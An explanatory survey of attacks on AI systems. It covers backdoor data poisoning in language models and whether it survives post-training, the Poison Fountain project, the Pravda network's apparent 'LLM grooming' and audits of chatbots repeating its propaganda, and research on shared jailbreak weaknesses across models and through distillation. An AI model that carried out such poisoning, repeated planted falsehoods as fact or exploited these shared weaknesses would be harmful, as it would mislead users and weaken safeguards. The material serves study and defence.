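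Whether post-training removes a backdoor planted in pretraining depends on the backdoor and possibly on the model. Souly and colleagues describe earlier experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters, in which backdoors that made the models produce gibberish survived post-training, while backdoors that made them give harmful answers mostly did not. In another study, backdoors survived better in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining.

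The researchers also trained the models with the German backdoor on further examples of German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Pythia lost it almost completely. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might likewise remove a backdoor for harmful answers, yet miss one that makes the model recommend a particular company or write insecure code.

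Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. To do so, they would have to plant text on the public web, get it past a developer's filters and show that it still affects the model after post-training. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. However, the defender must find 250 documents in a collection of many millions without knowing what they contain.

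### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group began a project called Poison Fountain, which openly tries to damage language models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the group asks website owners to hide links in their pages. The links are meant to lead the programs that collect training data to an almost endless supply of code with subtle errors. The group calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and writes on the project's website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

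The organisers of Poison Fountain are anonymous. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, says five people are involved, some of whom work for major American AI companies. It adds that the idea draws largely on Anthropic's research of October 2025. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* also mentions research in which small amounts of malicious data were enough to affect a model.

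That research offers little support for Poison Fountain's plan. The models poisoned with 250 documents wrote normally unless they saw the keyword, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general. Nightshade concentrates its altered pictures on particular prompts, but general damage depends on the share of bad data, so Poison Fountain would need many participating websites, and more of them as datasets grow. Faulty code might do more harm per token than the gibberish that Halder and colleagues tested, but developers already train on plenty of faulty code from the web.

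Faulty code is harder to filter out than gibberish because it looks normal. Developers could run some of it and discard what fails, but a program with a logic error may run without an error message. They could also recognise and block the sites that supply the poison, since participating websites only link to it. Landymore wrote in January that it was unclear how many websites would take part or whether AI companies could easily remove the material.

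No published evidence shows that Poison Fountain has damaged any model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider protest movement with the same aim, but it too presents harm to future models only as a possibility. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. But search summaries normally draw on pages fetched when the user asks a question, so the group probably did this without affecting any model's training.

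## The Pravda network and the answers of chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, may be exploiting the same weakness in AI search as the Reddit group, but on a much larger scale. It has published millions of articles since 2022. Hardly anyone reads them, and some researchers believe they are meant for language models.

### Millions of articles, few readers

The Pravda network, whose name is Russian for "truth", is separate from the older site pravda.ru. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 150 web domains in the network in its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The domains target 49 countries in dozens of languages. About 40 publish in Russian under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions. About 70 target Europe, including in languages with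 few speakers, such as Irish, and about 30 target countries elsewhere, such as Burkina Faso and Japan. The rest cover themes such as NATO. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own.

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. It found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites. TigerWeb's owner, the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko, previously worked for a firm that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government.

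The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. But the network's main English site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Its 67 channels on the messaging service Telegram averaged 43 followers each.

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites are probably meant for machines. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* quotes its reasoning: the network has grown rapidly, and faults such as trouble with scrolling make the sites hard for people to use. The nonprofit called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. NewsGuard reports that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading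 Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Viginum had also found that the network tries to push its pages up search rankings.

All of this evidence has other explanations. The sites may have few readers because they are bad, and automatic copying is cheap enough to continue without them. High search rankings attract people as well as chatbots. The network republishes Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. It also argues that a network built to exploit chatbots' blind spots would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies almost everything.

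People do come across the network's articles elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to them in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. So the theory about language models is plausible but unproven. Whether the articles affect a chatbot's answers matters more to its users than what the network intends.

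### Training or retrieval

A false article can affect a chatbot's answer through training, if the model learned the claim from it, or through retrieval, if the chatbot finds it while answering. Text planted for training has to get past the developer's filters, and its effect has to last through later training. A page planted for retrieval only has to rank well in one search, and it can work as soon as the search engine has indexed it.

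The simplest way to tell whether a claim came from retrieval or training is to ask the same model the same question with web search on and then off. A claim that appears only with search on probably came from retrieval. If it also appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training, or it may be agreeing with a question that assumes the claim is true. A researcher can check for such agreement by including false claims that nobody has ever published. A chatbot that accepts those as readily is not repeating planted material.

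Sometimes the dates alone show that a chatbot retrieved an article rather than learned its content in training. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), published on 6 March, reports a NewsGuard audit in which one chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. No developer could have trained and released a model in those two weeks, so the chatbot must have retrieved the article. NewsGuard explains grooming as the saturation of training data, but its examples, which link to recent articles, are mostly evidence of retrieval.

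There is better evidence that state media can affect models through training, though it concerns China. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research published in *Nature*, in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Models showed the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes a controlled test in which researchers gave an open model, Llama 2, extra pretraining on scripted state media, other state-controlled media or ordinary web text, then compared how favourable its answers were. They included ordinary text to show how much of any change came from extra training of any kind. One of the researchers concludes on the website solomonmg that state-controlled media in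 training data influences how models talk about politics. He adds that newer models complete phrases from state media from memory substantially more often than the models in the original study.

These findings don't transfer easily to the Pravda network. A government that controls its country's press supplies much of the text available in that language, while Pravda's English articles compete with the rest of the English-language web. Adopting a favourable tone is also different from repeating a particular false story as fact. Still, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that the model's developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data.

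### Questions that few reliable sources answer

Retrieval works badly when reliable sources have published nothing on a subject, a gap researchers call a data void. Suppose a chatbot reads the first ten search results, and a false story appears on 150 Pravda sites. If the question is whether NATO troops are fighting in Ukraine, thousands of newspaper articles compete for those ten places. If the question is about a secret laboratory that does not exist, newspapers have had no reason to write about it, so the Pravda pages can fill all ten.

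An invented event creates its own data void, which lasts until someone checks the story. NewsGuard (2025) blamed scarce or late reporting for many of the errors in its June 2025 audit, in which 11 models failed to refute false claims 40 percent of the time. Publishing a correction does not always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims.

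Reliable publishers create some of the gaps themselves. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block the programs that collect pages for AI companies, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to all.

Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that the press has debunked many times. None of the chatbots cited a Pravda site. When the researchers asked the same question about Armenia, Microsoft's Copilot cited a Pravda site all eight times.

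### NewsGuard's audits

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim, which produced 450 answers. In the neutral prompt, NewsGuard asked about the claim. In the leading prompt, it treated the claim as true and asked for more information. In the malign prompt, it tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution", as a debunk if it refuted the claim, and as a non-response if the chatbot declined to judge.

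NewsGuard has also run regular audits with false claims from the general news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two of them:

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined to judge | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| General news, August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Pravda claims, March 2025 | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| General news, August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

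Over that year, chatbots gained live web search and stopped declining to answer. They repeated false claims almost twice as often, but they also refuted more of them, which the title omits. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that its broader measure of failure, which includes refusals, fell from 49 to 35 percent. Anyone who thinks a false answer is worse than no answer will still conclude that the chatbots got worse.

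The scores for individual chatbots are based on few answers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude had the lowest error rate in August 2025, at 10 percent, followed by Google's Gemini at 17 percent. Euronews reports that the test used ten claims and three kinds of prompt for each, so Claude made three errors in 30 answers and Gemini made five.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots tested on ten new claims. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but the results in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) are available only to readers who fill in a form.

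In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR tested chatbots in a way closer to ordinary use. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, and left out the malign prompts. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it was right at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. Six chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time.

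Under this strict rule, NPR classed one Meta AI answer as "muddled" and counted it as a failure. The answer attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that Meta AI could not find official confirmation.

NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. It found that chatbots completely failed to challenge the falsehood less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse. Google's summaries refuted most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to refute most, although Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

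### The Harvard Kennedy School study

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester, England, and Bern, Switzerland. They ran four separate sessions for each chatbot in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed stories that only Pravda sites had published. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers.

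Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site. Four used the link to support the claim. The other 30 refuted the claim, but ten of those presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one warned that the site was known for disinformation.

NewsGuard's figure for citations is similar, at 56 of 450 answers, or 12 percent. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how often chatbots retrieve Pravda's articles, but differ on how often chatbots present their claims as true.

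Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that a chatbot trained on large amounts of Pravda text should refer to it on many subjects, but all 34 citations came from narrow questions. This is a reasonable argument against an effect through training, but a weaker one against manipulation through retrieval, because a data void puts nothing false into an answer until somebody publishes a false story. A network that copies every story will fill many voids without aiming at any. The researchers also don't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids.

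The sample is also smaller than it looks, because chatbots usually gave the same answer when asked again. All 34 citations came from five of the 52 possible combinations of chatbot and question, and 28 of the citations came from Copilot. With five other narrow questions, the citation rate could easily have been zero or twice as high.

### How the questions decide the result

Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, whereas two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the falsehood or were meant to elicit it. If NewsGuard's neutral questions had produced false answers 5 percent of the time, its other prompts would have had to produce them 48 percent of the time on average for the overall rate to reach 34 percent. That is plausible for prompts designed to make a chatbot fail. When NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Trump's platform Truth Social, which he had not done, six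 of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Neutral wording did not always prevent false answers, though. Four chatbots answered yes when asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full list of prompts and of confusing claims that a chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as disinformation. The first complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the test without all the prompts. The second is only partly right. Under its rules, NewsGuard puts refutations in a separate category but counts a false claim with a warning attached as misinformation.

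Chatbots' answers also depend on when they are tested. In November 2025, when the Truth Social and effigy stories had been famous for months, UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both stories and linked to fact-checkers.

Later studies cover a still wider range:

| Study | What the questions were about | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims |
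|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, asked neutrally | 416 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives, and news about Ukraine | nearly 90,000 | under 10% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian propaganda organisation | 3,000 | about 17% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, two thirds of the prompts leading or malign | 450 | 34% |
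| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | about 70% |

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is the largest study and the most reassuring. It describes a system that automatically wrote 6,000 questions, some based on Kremlin propaganda and some on news reports, and put them to five models. The answers agreed with the propaganda less than 10 percent of the time even when the question was based on it, and even less often for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did give the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

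*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), deliberately tested the worst case by using subjects on which GDI had shown that a data void existed. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin in 70 percent of 128 answers, and the French model Mistral Large in 71 percent. An older Claude had the best result in NewsGuard's 2025 ranking, repeating false claims in 10 percent of answers. Claude is unlikely to have become seven times more prone to repeating false claims in a year, so most of the difference must come from the questions, and some from GDI's inclusion of contested claims.

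The result from Demos, a British think tank, lies in between. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Demos asked five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation created by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About a sixth of the answers supported the claims, 52 percent refuted them, and 31 percent used them without naming their source. The last group would count as failures under only some scoring rules.

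So 5 percent and 70 percent can both be right. The low figures better reflect what most people see when they ask about the war. The high figures come from conditions closer to those of someone who has just heard a strange rumour and asks a chatbot whether it is true.

### Russian state media in Russian-language answers

Nearly all of these tests were in English. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent of those in English and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian. For Sweden's election the same year, the figure for answers in Russian was 20.9 percent.

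The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of these citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids cannot explain them. They also did not become more frequent as the election approached, although a campaign to influence it would probably have produced such an increase. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. An assistant that searches in Russian finds what Russian-language publishers have written, and the Russian state controls many of the largest of these publishers.

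The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source was state-owned. Assistants treat domestic sources similarly. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. Nearly half the answers cited a site that looked like a local newspaper but had ties to a political network, and only one of the 168 identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that supply this information, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check who owns a site.

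A company could exploit the same weakness to sell things. When a product launches, there may be no independent reviews, so a chatbot asked for an opinion may find only pages that the seller wrote or paid for.

### What providers have changed

After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google told NPR it had updated some of its answers, but objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. DuckDuckGo said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. Repairs like these can improve the score on a published test without improving answers about new rumours.

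GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude from retrieval. NewsGuard doubts that blocking Pravda would achieve much, because the network keeps adding domains and its stories are also available from the outlets it copies. The Latvian figures support that doubt, since removing every Pravda link would have left 99 percent of the hostile citations in place. FDD wants AI companies to rank all state-controlled media lower, which would affect far more of those citations. But a Russian government source may be the best source for a user who asks what that government has said, provided the chatbot identifies it as a government source.

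Such a label is also harder to evade than a block, because a network gains little by moving to a new domain if chatbots treat every unfamiliar site with caution. NPR found that ChatGPT sometimes does this already. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts.

### From answers to beliefs

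These audits show that chatbots sometimes retrieve propaganda and sometimes repeat it. They cannot show how often real users encounter it, because researchers chose the questions. A falsehood that appears in 70 percent of answers to a question does little harm if nobody asks that question. Only the AI companies know what people ask, and Alyukov and colleagues propose that the companies publish aggregate figures.

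None of these studies questioned the people who read the answers, so they don't show whether anyone came to believe the claims. A false claim may be more convincing from a chatbot than from a website with 955 visitors a month, especially if the reader never opens the source. But people who ask why Zelensky banned Truth Social may already believe that he did. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask people what they believe, have some use a chatbot and others an ordinary search engine, and ask them all again some weeks later.

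## How often different systems share the same weakness

Suppose ten organisations each face a 5 percent chance that a particular attack gets past their mail filter. They can all use the same filter, or ten filters that fail independently.

| | One shared filter | Ten independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one organisation fails | 5% | 40% |
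| Chance that all ten fail | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

Sharing a tool makes failures rarer but much larger. An organisation considering only its own risk has no reason to prefer either arrangement, because that risk is 5 percent in both cases. The difference matters to an insurer or a government that would have to deal with all ten failures at once.

The figures in the table apply to an attacker who gets only one try. An attacker who can test attacks beforehand will keep changing them until one works. If each new version has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, 14 versions give slightly better than even odds that at least one passes, and 45 versions give 90 percent. Finding a version that beats the shared filter takes 20 tests on average, and that version works against all ten organisations. Beating ten independent filters takes about 200 tests, and the attacker must also get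 hold of all ten filters to test on. Attackers therefore gain far more from testing against a widely shared filter, so the 5 percent is unlikely to stay the same in both columns.

Real products fall somewhere between the two columns. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure where.

### Monoculture without an attacker

Computer scientists took the word monoculture from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. In a 2003 report, the security researcher Daniel Geer and six co-authors applied the idea to Microsoft, whose dominance they considered a security risk. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) cites that report for the point that one attack can bring down a network of computers running identical software.

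In this version of the argument, a monoculture works well until something unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even under normal conditions, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than anything it replaces.

A small invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. Ana and Ben would both do the job well, and Carl would do it badly. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own reviewer or rent the same algorithm, and chance decides which firm hires first. The algorithm is the better judge:

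| Where the ranking puts Carl | Firm's own reviewer | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 50% |
| Last | 40% | 45% |

This example assumes that the reviewers and the algorithm err independently, and that any ranking is as likely to put Ana above Ben as Ben above Ana. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the top applicant and the second hires the next one on the same list. One of them therefore hires Carl unless he is ranked last, so his chance of being hired is 55 percent.

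If both firms use their own reviewers, the first firm hires Carl 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent of cases, the second firm chooses between Carl and one good applicant. Its reviewer prefers Carl 40 percent of the time. He is first on its list 20 percent of the time and second 40 percent of the time, and in half of the cases where he is second, the first firm has already hired the applicant above him. The chance that either firm hires Carl is therefore 20 + 0.8 × 40, or 52 percent, so the less accurate reviewers do better together.

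The firms will still choose the algorithm. This table shows the chance that a firm ends up with Carl:

| | Rival uses its reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 26% | 29% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 14.5% | 27.5% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But once both firms use it, each has a 27.5 percent chance of hiring Carl, when it could have had a 26 percent chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

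Their theorem shows that for reviewers of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that will leave them worse off, provided the rankings meet two conditions. When two independent rankings differ on who is best, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Not every shared algorithm does harm. If this one had put Carl last 65 percent of the time, the firms would have hired him only 35 percent of the time, and sharing would have been the right choice.

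The loss in the example is small, and later theory suggests that large losses are unusual. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe a result showing that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the market always achieves at least half of the best possible outcome and usually comes much closer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

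The theorem also depends on competition. Once one firm has hired Ana, the other can't, but a company that blocks a malicious message doesn't stop another company from doing the same. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about spam filters or malware detectors. The reason the reviewers won still applies, though, because a fresh judgment can correct a mistake that a second reading of the same list would only repeat.

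### Rival services that make the same mistakes

A second classifier is less useful as a check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured this overlap in errors among commercial services. They used records of how services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others performed on 11 test datasets between 2020 and 2022. The services recognised facial expressions, understood spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive or negative, with three competing services for each task.

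If three services fail independently, the chance that all of them get an item wrong is the product of their error rates. For four of the collections, the comparison looks like this:

| Test items | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
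| Faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

In all 11 collections, the services failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Often, about half of the best service's mistakes were shared by both rivals. At least one rival got the other half right, but a customer would need some way of knowing which service to believe.

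The problem persisted as the services improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service became noticeably better at classifying one set of reviews. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but made new mistakes on 78 others that the other two already got wrong, so the number of shared failures stayed the same. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, shared failures made up 27 percent of the mistakes a service could have corrected but only about 10 percent of those it did correct.

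Some items are harder than others, and the services were more likely to fail together on faces whose expressions people also disagreed about. But they sometimes failed together on faces that nearly everyone read the same way. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times harder than average, which they considered extreme. They suspected that the services shared training data or components, but the suppliers had disclosed too little for them to check.

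People also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-cancer classifiers with two dermatologists on 656 photographs, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the classifiers' did. Replacing a shared algorithm with human judgment therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. The hiring example assumed that its reviewers' errors were independent, which favored the reviewers.

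### More accurate language models agree more when they are wrong

Shared errors are easier to measure in language models, because thousands of them have answered the same multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and more answer choices, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

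Random guessing is a low baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because multiple-choice questions usually include one tempting wrong answer that two quite different models may both choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the averages.

On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same underlying design agreed about 8 points more often. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. A buyer who picks the most accurate model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

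Models released under different companies' names may still be related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, but it is hard to believe that separately built models would agree so closely.

In one experiment, 20 language models rated 60 real résumés for the same jobs, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the 20 firms each used a different model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and independent experts would have rejected them too.

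In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person, and the researchers compared the hires with their own ratings of the applicants. The firms did worst when they all used a single model chosen at random. They did best when they used the newest models from five companies. A random mixture was more varied, but accuracy helped more than variety did.

### One supplier and 156 employers

The largest study of a shared tool in actual use also concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with short online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

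For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random players. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation. The other 42 percent did not, and probably no person looked at their applications. Most employers had their own classifiers, though 42 classifiers served more than one employer. But applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics used the same results, even poor ones, for every client they applied to during that time.

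Of the people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42 percent of its applicants, about 1 person in 6,000 would have been rejected by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison that allowed for some positions being stricter than others, and they still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications they examined. However, only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent is about 21 people, and 84 percent of all applicants applied just once.

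For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Those firms used a variety of screening methods, and the same applicant failed everywhere about as often as would be expected if each firm had decided independently. They take this as a sign that the excess of such failures at pymetrics may come from employers sharing a single supplier.

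The contrast is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every firm to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and even ten separate employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how much of the excess came from the shared supplier.

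To see what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its classifiers. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But an applicant who chose among positions similar to those they had already tried would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the classifiers had been independent. So even classifiers from one supplier, using the same game results, differed enough that applying to more positions helped. Differences between spam filters likewise make it easier for a spammer who keeps trying to get a rejected message through.

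### Counting the attacks needed to break a group of models

All these measurements concern errors that occur without an attacker. Two classifiers may misread the same blurred photographs and still need different attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary testing would never include. Transferability, the usual measure of shared vulnerability to attack, is measured for one attack at a time, but an attacker can use several, and none of them has to work on every system.

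Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore count how many attacks it takes. Their measure, Systemic Adversarial Robustness, starts from a group of M models and a share of them that the attacker wants to break:

SAR = (fewest attacks that together break at least that share) / M

A low value means that a few attacks are enough, so the models have weaknesses in common. Take four models, W, X, Y and Z, and suppose that only three attacks exist:

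| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | W and X |
| 2 | Y and Z |
| 3 | X and Y |

Any one attack breaks half of the models, so SAR for half the group is 1/4, or 0.25. Breaking all four takes attacks 1 and 2, so SAR for the whole group is 2/4, or 0.5. That value would be 1 if each model needed its own attack, and 0.25 if one attack broke them all. Testing the models one at a time would not distinguish these three cases, because every model can be broken in each.

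With real models, nobody has a complete list of attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken enough. This can use more attacks than necessary. In the example, the search might begin with attack 3, which breaks as many models as either of the others. It would then need both attack 1 and attack 2 to finish, giving 0.75 instead of the true value of 0.5.

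They proved a limit on this kind of waste:

k ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k

Here k is the true minimum, k̂ is the number of attacks the search uses, and τ is the number of models it has to break. α measures how good the search is at each step. If the best possible input would break ten models and the search finds one that breaks five, α is 0.5. For eight models and a perfect search, the formula allows k̂ to be up to about three times k. In practice nobody can observe α, because nobody knows the best possible input. The reported figure is always an upper bound, so a group of models may be easier to break than reported, but not harder.

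A test on handwritten digits compared three groups of 20 classifiers. The classifiers in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in their training examples and training methods, and those in the third differed in network design as well. The third group was considerably harder to break with a few attacks than the other two. Changing the data without changing the design helped much less.

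### Distillation as a source of common flaws

Models with different names and designs can be trained on the outputs of the same model, a practice called distillation. Developers usually do this to get some of a stronger model's ability at low cost. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained this way can pick up traits from the original model that nobody can see in the training examples.

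The researchers tested whether weaknesses spread in this way. They used two groups of models: eight open models from five developers, and six others, five of which were versions of Qwen. They trained both groups first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they counted how many different disguises it took to get harmful answers from the models to 100 harmful requests.

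| Mean number of attacks needed | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| To break all eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| To break four of the eight | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| To break all six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| To break three of the six | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The number fell in both groups, but at different stages. The group of eight models lost most of its variety because of the first teacher, and the group of six because of the second. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that neither teacher is consistently worse.

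The experiment leaves some doubt about the cause. Further training often makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and a generally weaker model is vulnerable to more attacks, including those designed for other models. In a separate test on ten small models, individual resistance fell by 5.3 percent and the group measure by 15 percent, so general weakening probably explains part of the result but not all. A better comparison would give each student a different teacher and the same amount of training. If those groups kept their variety, the shared teacher would be the cause.

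When the search failed to break enough models, the team recorded the highest possible value, so a drop in the average could also mean that the search succeeded more often on the distilled models. The researchers could also look inside the models, which someone attacking a commercial service usually can't.

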